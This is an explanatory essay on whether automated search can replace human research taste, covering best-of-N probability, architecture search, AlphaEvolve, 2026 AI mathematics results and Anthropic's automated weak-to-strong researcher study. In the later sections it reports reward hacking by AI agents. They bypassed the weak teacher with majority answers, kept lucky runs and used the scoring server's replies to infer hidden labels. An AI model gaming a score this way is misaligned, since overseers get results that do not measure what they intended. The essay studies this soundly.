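# Can Automated Search Replace Research Taste? Proxies, Judgement and the Choice of Research Directions

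## What is research taste, and what would it mean to replace it?

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results where no rule gives the answer. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often use the phrase, usually about people. They now use it about machines too, because AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can write the code for an experiment, run it and report the results. Someone or something still has to decide which experiments to run, and people disagree about whether that takes taste or only enough computing power to try everything.

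Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for reducing a small language model's mistakes in arithmetic. She could add worked examples to the training data, penalise wrong intermediate steps, or teach the model to call a calculator. Her computing budget covers two tests. If she picked two ideas at random, she would have a one in five chance of including the best one. She expects to do better than that, and if she has worked in the field for ten years she probably will, though she may not be able to state a rule for how she chooses. Unless a colleague tests the other eight ideas, she will never find out how well they would have worked.

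Those missing results make taste slow to learn. Testing an idea properly can take months, as Olah (2021) pointed out in *Research Taste Exercises*, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. He suggested quicker substitutes, such as asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. These ratings are less reliable than real experiments, but she can collect far more of them.

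### The parts of taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for AI models, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Problem choice is the first of these abilities, which in the example means deciding that arithmetic mistakes are worth studying. Experimental taste covers everything after that, from choosing which two ideas to test to interpreting the results.

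Interpretation is easy to overlook because a result looks like a plain number. If a researcher trains the same model twice with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), the two scores will differ a little, and an improvement smaller than that difference may be luck. Jaffe and Sherburn had human experts and AI models work on the same problems and read transcripts of both. In their first experiment, the strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and they later dismissed any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model from Anthropic, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

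Researchers have tended to expect machines to take over small decisions before large ones. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. They considered choosing a research direction and analysing results among the hardest tasks to automate. They disagreed about planning experiments in detail, which some advisers already leave to students. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging. That forecast now looks too cautious, at least for experiments, because two years later the best model in TasteVal matched the experts with less than half the computing time.

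The evidence on larger choices is harder to interpret, partly because people define taste differently. Olah uses the term to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, include the choice of what to read and which methods to try. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents identified the directions a field went on to pursue far more readily than its concrete approaches, which is nearly the opposite of what Owen's interviews would suggest. However, identifying where a field is heading is easier than judging where it ought to go, and a comparison with published papers cannot separate the two. TasteVal gives every model its problem, so it does not test problem choice at all, as Jaffe and Sherburn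 acknowledge.

Proposing ten research ideas and choosing the two that deserve the budget are different skills. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) measured them separately. Six AI models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. They ranked the five before any experiment ran. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones, which provides results that a researcher who could fund only two of ten ideas would never see.

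Of 415 proposals, 194 passed as sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked proposal matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the first experiment the model had written down. The auditors were language models too, so the finding depends on how well they judge value. Still, it suggests that a model can be good at proposing experiments but mediocre at ranking them.

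### Automated search, and where people enter it

Automated search avoids some of this weakness by choosing between ideas after testing them instead of before. A machine proposes an idea, tests it and scores the result. It then compares the score with earlier ones, selects what to build on, and repeats the process until it reaches a target or uses up its budget.

*When AI builds itself* describes a small loop of this kind that Anthropic runs with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites the code and times the result, so nobody has to know in advance which rewrites are good. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours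 to reach a speed-up of four times.

People normally choose the problem, the range of ideas the machine may try, the score, and the stopping rule for such a loop. These choices are easy to miss because people make them before the machine starts. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building each of TasteVal's eight problems took 30 hours on average. They forbade certain moves, such as training on the data that produces the visible score. They also wrote the scoring code and ended each run after 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Within those limits, the model under test proposed each experiment, a second AI agent carried it out and reported the results, and the model used them to design the next experiment.

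Small changes to any of these settings can lead a search to a different result. In the arithmetic example, a score that counts correct answers will probably favour the calculator. If the researcher wants a model that can do sums unaided, she has to include that requirement in the score or the list of permitted ideas, because the search has no other information about what she wants.

The range of ideas that agents explore needs careful management. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using a much weaker one as its teacher. This is a problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. Each AAR received a different and deliberately vague starting point. Without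 these starting points, the agents all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Prescribing a fixed workflow also badly hurt progress.

### What the score stands for

The true value of a research result is how well it serves the aims of the people who want it. For the arithmetic project, that might mean that a pharmacist can rely on the doses a model calculates. The score in a search is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of true value, such as the share of correct answers on a published set of arithmetic problems.

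Olah's mentor ratings are also a proxy, and not everyone trusts them. In a reply Olah printed, Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in that but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be interviewed about it.

Goodhart's law, named after the longtime Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or machines optimise for it. The law therefore applies when a search optimises for a proxy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for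 the measures the banks had chosen.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant it as a joke, and in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people quote now comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

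Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, people would marry and have children anyway. Goodhart's law takes several forms, some of which can occur without bad faith.

Checkable tasks, which a program can score automatically and reliably, avoid much of this trouble. In a formal proof, for example, a proof checker verifies every step. But this doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving, so someone still has to choose what to prove.

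Jaffe and Sherburn write that problems at the frontier of AI rarely have a proxy as clean as theirs, and that researchers usually have to build their own measure of progress. To see how much this matters, they hid the score on four of their problems. The two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. Both models built substitute tests in almost every run. The older model, Claude Opus 4.5, built most of its tests from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

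A held-out test uses data or problems that the search did not use. For instance, Anthropic's researchers took the two best methods that the AARs had found on chat tasks and tried them on mathematics and coding. One of the methods made the coding results worse, so without this test it would have wrongly seemed to work in general.

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. One AAR found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to always choose the most common answer. This method doesn't show what a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified this and similar entries.

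### Three different claims about replacement

People who say that machines will replace research taste may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

They may mean that search makes taste unnecessary. If tests became cheap enough, the researcher could run all ten of her ideas, or ten thousand, instead of guessing which to try. After its AARs far outscored two human researchers on the same problem, Anthropic suggested that the "sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for missing taste, and that agents could find by brute force what a researcher with very good taste would have come up with. How many trials make up for a given lack of skill can partly be calculated. The argument also requires a score that can tell good results from bad. Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, and acknowledged that most alignment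 problems are not so neat. It expected the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Evaluating results is part of taste, so volume would replace the guess about what to try but leave much of the judgement in place.

A separate claim is that machines can acquire taste. Here the budget still covers only two tests, but a machine picks them at least as well as the researcher would. Anthropic suggests in *When AI builds itself* that taste "might be just another AI capability", something that systems fail at for a time and then get good at, as they did with explaining jokes. Its evidence comes from 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge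 preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the figures are better evidence that models are improving than that they generally choose better than researchers. If machines do acquire taste, the number of tests will matter less, because a machine that chooses well wastes fewer of them.

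The third claim is that machines can take over the aims that taste serves. Olah's exercises include a question about the underlying goals of one's taste. A person may simply want to understand something, find research fun, or hope to make the world better in some particular way. A machine could learn to predict every choice the arithmetic researcher makes and still be working towards her goal of getting the pharmacist's doses right. To take over the aim, it would have to decide what the work is for, and people would have to let it. Success in a loop like the speed-up test is not evidence that a machine can do this, because people decided what would count as success before the loop began.

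Companies do not seem to have handed that decision to AI agents. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. What the companies choose to delegate does not show whether agents would do this work well.

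## When can many cheap trials stand in for good judgement?

The main argument for search is that testing an idea shows how good it is, whereas a researcher who relies on taste has to guess. A little probability theory shows to what extent this argument holds.

### How many tests is a good guess worth?

Suppose that the true values of the ideas in some field follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An idea with a value of 1 is better than about 84% of the others, and an idea with a value of 2 is better than about 98%. Suppose also that the test is exact, meaning that it shows an idea's value without any error. If a machine tests N ideas at random and keeps the best, the expected value of that best idea is

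∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of ideas worse than x. The formula weights each possible value x by the chance that one of the N ideas has that value while the other N − 1 are worse. The answer is about 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 tests to 100 adds 0.97 to the expected best result, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. When the number of tests, N, is large, the expected best grows very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of N. But it never stops growing, even if the machine has no understanding of the field.

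Suppose a judge picks one idea without testing anything, and her guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, so they account for a quarter of the variation between ideas. If her guesses are on the same scale as the values, the expected value of any idea is half her guess. Her favourite out of 100 ideas has an expected guess of 2.51, so its expected value is about 1.25. A machine that tests six random ideas does about as well.

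| Ideas on the list | Expected best after testing all of them | Expected value of the judge's favourite, untested | Random tests that match the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | about 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 23 |

Each time her list grows tenfold, the number of random tests needed to match her choice only about doubles. Even a much better judge, with a correlation of 0.8, would expect about 2.0 from a list of 100, which a machine could match with 28 random tests. Neither judge is needed to pick the winner if a test takes a minute, but if it takes six months, even six tests are three years of work.

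Judgement and testing also work well together. The researcher in the earlier example had ten ideas for reducing arithmetic mistakes and could test only two. If she picks two at random, the expected value of the better one is 0.56. If her guesses correlate with value at 0.5 and she tests her two favourites, it is about 1.14, nearly as high as if she had tested five at random.

### When good ideas are rare

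The bell curve suits fields where most ideas are middling and a few are good. In other research, such as screening compounds for a new drug, nearly every idea fails and an occasional one works. If one idea in 1,000 works, a machine that picks at random needs 1,000 tests on average to find one, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. A researcher whose taste raises the hit rate to one in 100 needs 100 tests on average, and about 300 for the same 95% chance. A tenfold better hit rate saves nine tenths of the tests, however rare success is.

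In this example, taste saves 900 tests on average. Whether that matters depends on how long each test takes. If a test takes one second, the saving is 15 minutes of computing, which is hardly worth an expert's time, but if it takes a month, the saving is 75 years.

Running many trials is not much use without a reliable way to recognise success. If only one idea in 1,000 worked and the test wrongly passed one failure in 100, a machine that tried 1,000 ideas would find about ten false successes along with the real one, and someone would need judgement to tell them apart.

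The machine also has to be able to propose good ideas, because no number of trials will find an idea it cannot propose. Its ideas need to differ from one another too. If 100 ideas share an approach that may or may not be promising, and their values therefore have a correlation of 0.5, the expected value of the best one falls from 2.51 (for unrelated ideas) to 1.77, the same as for 16 unrelated ideas. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when its AARs, without varied starting points, all settled on similar ideas.

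### Slow experiments and long projects

So far each idea has stood alone. Most research projects are sequences, in which one result determines what to try next.

If a project involves ten decisions, each between two options, and only one combination works, a researcher who can test each decision separately needs at most ten tests. If she finds out only at the end whether the whole project worked, she should expect to try about 512 of the 1,024 possible combinations. A colleague who is right four times out of five at each decision would get the whole sequence right about once in nine attempts, provided her mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A modest advantage in judgement therefore compounds over a long project when feedback comes late.

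If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten experiments that each last a month will take ten months, however many computers a researcher has. She could save time by starting every possible follow-up at once, but the number of follow-ups doubles at each step.

Biomedical experiments are slow and expensive, and their results are often only partly informative. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast them with mathematics and program search, where a machine can check each candidate almost immediately and at negligible cost. They credit this quick checking with improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. For biomedicine, they envisage AI reviewing hypotheses continually as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

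### Taste as a feel for informative experiments

Oliver Sourbut, who has written a series of essays on exploration in AI, has an account of taste that fits this arithmetic. He says research progress depends on how many experiments people run, how much general insight they draw from each result, and how well they choose the experiments. He places taste in the third factor, as a learned sense of which experiments are likely to be informative.

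Taste then works almost as a multiplier on experimental resources. Doubling it makes a laboratory's experiments useful twice as often, which yields as many useful experiments as doubling its computing power. The same is true when successes are rare, where a tenfold better hit rate has the same effect as ten times the computing power. The multiplier fits the bell curve less well, because there the number of tests that better taste can replace depends on how many tests are run.

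Sourbut thinks that people acquire taste mainly by learning how experiments turn out, either firsthand or through textbooks and conversations with experts. Taste is also specific to a field, so a good chemist who moves into AI has some useful general habits but has to learn afresh which experiments tend to produce useful results. Taste also goes out of date, because when researchers learn something new, they move on to questions that resemble their past experience a little less, and their instincts become less reliable. This may happen quickly in a field that moves as fast as AI.

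An AI developer can therefore gain only so much by training a model on old laboratory notes and interviews with experts, since that knowledge will also go out of date. The model would have to keep learning from new experiments. It would have some advantage here, because many copies could pool their observations, giving the model far more results to learn from than any person sees in a career.

Sourbut suspects that a machine would get sharply diminishing returns from thinking harder about which experiment to run. If thinking means producing more proposals and choosing the most promising, the returns flatten as they do for random tests, and for the same reason. He adds that real reasoning should do somewhat better, because a person or a machine can refine an earlier proposal instead of starting again.

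His account is a theory with little measurement behind it, and he acknowledges that he does not know some of the quantities involved, such as how fast taste goes out of date. If this happens slowly, experienced researchers will keep an advantage for years. But if it happens fast, whoever runs the most experiments now will soon have the best taste, and running many trials would give machines better judgement as well as more attempts.

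### Architecture search and the choice of a range

In the late 2010s AI researchers tried to automate expert judgement in this way when designing neural networks. Experts had worked out good architectures, or arrangements of layers and connections, by slow trial and error. In neural architecture search, a program proposed architectures, tested them and used the scores to propose better ones. Some of these programs were elaborate, imitating evolution or training a second neural network to suggest architectures.

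Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared such methods with picking architectures at random. Their only aid to random search was to stop training a network early if it was doing badly. On CIFAR-10, a standard image recognition test, random search reached an error rate of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On a standard language test, where lower scores are better, random search scored 56.4 and ENAS scored 56.3.

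A more sophisticated method, DARTS, still beat this version of random search. Li and Talwalkar then tried random search with another shortcut, in which all the candidate networks share one set of trained weights. This gave the best result of any architecture search up to then on the language test, and a highly competitive one on images.

Blind trials did well here within a range that people had already narrowed. The programs in these comparisons designed only a small building block, called a cell, which was repeated in a larger pattern to form the whole network. For the language test, a cell had eight nodes, and the program chose an operation for each from a short list of standard mathematical operations. Li and Talwalkar used the same ranges as DARTS.

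If architectures picked at random from a range do almost as well as those found by an elaborate search of the same range, the range is probably full of decent architectures, and its designers deserve much of the credit. One could test this inference directly by running the same random search over a much wider range and measuring how much worse the results were.

The episode also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a search method is good or just lucky. Most of the earlier papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single run. The quality of the best architecture varies a good deal from run to run, so one lucky run could make a method look superior. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences since 2018, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

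Researchers also had some trouble making trials in architecture search both quick and accurate. The first searches trained every candidate network fully, which took thousands of days of processor time. Shortcuts such as shared weights cut that time by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, but they gave a less accurate estimate of how good each network was.

### AlphaEvolve and the value of better proposals

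Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name in which language models propose programs and automatic evaluators score them. It reports improvements to 14 algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). One of them multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

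In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that scores as well as possible on some measure, such as the densest packing of shapes. A person writes the evaluator and supplies a simple starting program. The system then keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones in each round. The system also needs to preserve some variety, because correlated ideas are worth less than independent ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve's methods for choosing programs balance diversity against score.

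Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good object, instead of programs that produce one directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the best object it found. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model could therefore supply the strategy for millions of brute-force trials that each took little compute.

The system rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several. On some problems it fell short of mathematicians' existing results.

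The results also give some idea of how many fewer proposals a search needs when the proposals are better. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small language models and needed millions of proposals per problem, while AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs thousands. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as how much information they give the model, so better proposals may not account for the whole difference.

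A cleaner comparison varied only the language model. On a fairly simple problem about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to do equally well. Since it cost 15 to 30 times less to use, it was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions that the expensive one did. Extra trials could make up for the cheap model's weaker proposals only when it was capable of producing good answers.

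Good proposals can matter even when testing is cheap. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and one proposer's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than random ones but vary just as much. The best of 10 ideas from this proposer will be about as good as the best of 110 random ideas, and the best of 100 will be about as good as the best of 2,600. The longer the search runs, the more random trials each of its proposals replaces.

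A language model is a proposer of this kind. It is trained on a vast amount of human writing and code, including many accounts of what worked, so its suggestions already contain a good deal of judgement. When a search that uses a language model succeeds, the success is due partly to this judgement and not to the trials alone.

People add judgement too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice almost always improved the result. In one experiment they asked for the smallest set of points in a finite grid that satisfies a rule about lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets only slightly smaller than the whole grid. They then added a hint that a much smaller set was possible, giving its approximate size but no method. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets close to that size, and later matched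 it.

Preparing a problem reportedly took up to a few hours on average, far less than expected with traditional methods. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. The difference probably depends on how easily someone can write down what a good answer is. This is nearly trivial for a packing problem, but for many scientific problems it is most of the work, and search doesn't reduce it.

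When Georgiev and colleagues increased the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result much sooner but used more language model calls in total, which made the search more expensive. Sourbut's theory would predict this, since the results of one experiment cannot inform the design of others running at the same time.

In November 2025, "Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" concluded that AlphaEvolve excelled at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to look for, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Within a year, other AI systems were solving many problems that need such insights.

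### What happened in mathematics in 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a writer using the name djbinder reported in early December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which djbinder considers unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

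Mathematics meets the conditions for search better than almost any other field, because a proof checker such as Lean provides an exact test that takes very little effort to run. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the largest single release, OpenAI's 722 papers on 372 open problems, published on 6 October. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for difficult new mathematics. Lean only checks the proof of a formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

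The trials were also cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly put this at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the trials cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total. That is roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem with a result, and a mathematician might spend years on one such problem.

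OpenAI said that it got most of these results by giving a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, rather than by generating thousands of attempts at each problem and keeping the one that passed. Most of the results are therefore not examples of volume replacing taste. An earlier batch was even cheaper. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress towards the main result for at least a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at its standard prices.

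A model may well try and abandon many approaches during three hours of thinking, so some search probably happens inside each attempt. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results. Still, a few hours of thinking would achieve almost nothing without good judgement about which approaches to try. A proof of 100 steps with only ten options at each would have 10^100 possible sequences, far more than any computer could check. Mathematicians had proof checkers for decades before 2026, but they lacked a machine that could propose steps worth checking.

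One of the October results illustrates this. The question was whether an algorithm could decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They hoped to extend the result to fractions by defining the whole numbers in terms of fractions in a particular restricted way, but nobody found a way to do so. The model proved that no algorithm exists for fractions either, without using such a definition. Choosing a new approach to a fixed goal is close to what experimental taste means in other sciences.

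The kinds of result support the same conclusion. Brute force is well suited to finding a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general claim. Leech and colleagues classed only 78 of the 372 October results as counterexamples, and most as general proofs.

Some results did take large amounts of computing. OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. But Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a weekly column for Quanta Magazine, notes that a long programme of human research had made the result possible.

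The 2026 results are therefore better evidence that machines have acquired judgement about how to solve problems than that many trials make such judgement unnecessary. Trying many problems did help, because OpenAI could pose 4,000 and publish whatever the model solved. But this method selects for problems the model can solve, and doesn't show which of them were worth solving.

Everyone relied on people's earlier choices about which questions were worth asking. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed as major open problems, so mathematicians had already asked them and cared about the answers. Another popular source of open problems is the collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom gathered on a website. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, so a machine could have answered a question that nobody meant to ask, but Bloom worked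 out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a more deliberate process for its benchmark of open problems. Working mathematicians propose problems, an editorial board judges whether each is notable enough, and the benchmark includes only those whose solutions a computer can check. This last requirement makes testing easy, but it excludes important questions whose answers are hard to check, such as which new definitions would make a subject clearer.

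Counting solved problems is itself a fallback, used when the value of research is hard to measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that the number of new papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year, but that the value of the extra work was difficult to judge. METR instead used what it called a crude metric, the rate at which people and machines were solving problems from existing lists, the oldest of which is David Hilbert's from 1900.

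## What happened when AI agents ran whole research projects?

For the mathematics results of 2026, people had already posed the problems, and a proof checker could test many of the answers. Experimental research rarely starts with a set problem or an automatic way to check the answer. In four studies that year, AI agents were given complete AI research projects and left to work for days, coming up with ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. In two studies, both from Anthropic, the agents worked towards a numerical score and did far better than human researchers. In the other two, by Epoch AI and by a team led from Princeton University, the agents had to produce a good research paper and fell well short.

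### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's April 2026 study was about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check all their work. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. The weaker one stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, often wrongly, and the stronger one learns from these labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without copying the mistakes and outperforms the weaker model.

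Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and a student with about four billion. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

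The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches if it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 65% right has a PGR of 0.25, and one that gets 80% right has a PGR of 1.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method, for example, trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another trained it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

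Anthropic's nine AARs worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace with code for the earlier methods, and could propose ideas, train models and analyse results in any order. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. They did not have the correct labels, so they sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Within five days, or 800 hours of work across the nine agents, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

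The comparison shows that a week of tuning does not get known methods very far on this problem, but not what two good researchers would have invented, because the authors only tuned existing methods while the agents could try anything. The agents also had more time than the two people, who would put in about 110 hours in a week at eight hours a day. And since the server accepted unlimited submissions, the agents' 0.97 is the highest of many noisy scores on the same test, which tends to be partly luck.

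Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's own internal representation of the text, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues found the second method rather alien. They also report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers would probably have missed some good methods if they had relied on their own taste to choose directions.

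### Why the agents needed different starting points

The nine agents' different starting points were only hints. Anthropic suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and that another consider giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents received no suggestions.

Wen and colleagues measured how widely each team was searching. They had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's ideas at each step, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is 0 if all nine agents work in the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one.

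The team without suggestions concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. It finished well behind the other team but still scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues tried several other ways of organising the agents while developing the system. They did not test these at full scale, but saw the same patterns in many smaller runs.

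The fixed workflow required every agent to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check and then train fully. This hurt progress because some ideas depend on an assumption that a small experiment could test before training. Agents that followed the fixed steps went straight from the plan to a compute-intensive training run, while agents without them tested the assumption first and continued only if it held.

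Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also did much worse. The ideas were heavily concentrated in a few families, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many also sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents working through the list wasted computing time on ideas that earlier results would have ruled out, whereas an agent that comes up with ideas as it goes can change course after an early failure.

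Evolutionary selection like AlphaEvolve's can maintain variety by favouring neglected directions, but it uses only each experiment's score. Suppose a promising method scores badly because the updates to the model grew out of control during training. Evolutionary selection may drop the whole direction, whereas an agent can find the problem in the training log, change a setting and rerun the experiment.

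AlphaEvolve still does very well, perhaps because its trials take less time. Its evaluators can often score a program in seconds or minutes, so the system can tolerate losing a good idea to a careless mistake. In Anthropic's study, a single training run could take up to two hours, which made it much more valuable to know why a run failed.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing some tuning of settings but no changes to the methods. In these tasks a model judges whether a solution or a piece of code is correct. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but failed on code, because it depended heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The strong mathematics results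 make it unlikely that the original 0.97 was mostly luck.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The half-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its news post. But Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as a method that estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and it scored only 0.78 in the original search. The technical report is more detailed and probably right. If so, the trial does not show whether the agents' best method would have worked at that scale.

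Wen and colleagues suspect the method failed because they did not get a clear enough signal from the larger model. They asked it only to choose between reply A and reply B, without reasoning first. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with, and such a method may not transfer however carefully someone applies it.

Besides choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, the agents hacked the reward by keeping whichever training runs happened to score best and by using the server's replies to work out hidden labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

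The agents found so many ways to solve the mathematics and coding tasks without using the weak teacher that Wen and colleagues ran the search on the chat task, where the score was harder to cheat. An automated search could not have made this choice by following its own score, because the score would have looked better on the tasks where cheating was easy.

### Does volume make up for taste?

Wen and colleagues make a slightly different version of Anthropic's claim that volume might compensate for taste. They consider it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity" if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well. In their example, modelling how likely each label is to be correct sounds elegant but may do worse than simply having a model learn from its own outputs.

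The undirected team is the best evidence for this claim, because its agents far outscored the tuned methods without being told where to look. The suggestions that helped the other team were so vague that writing them probably took little taste, as long as they differed from one another.

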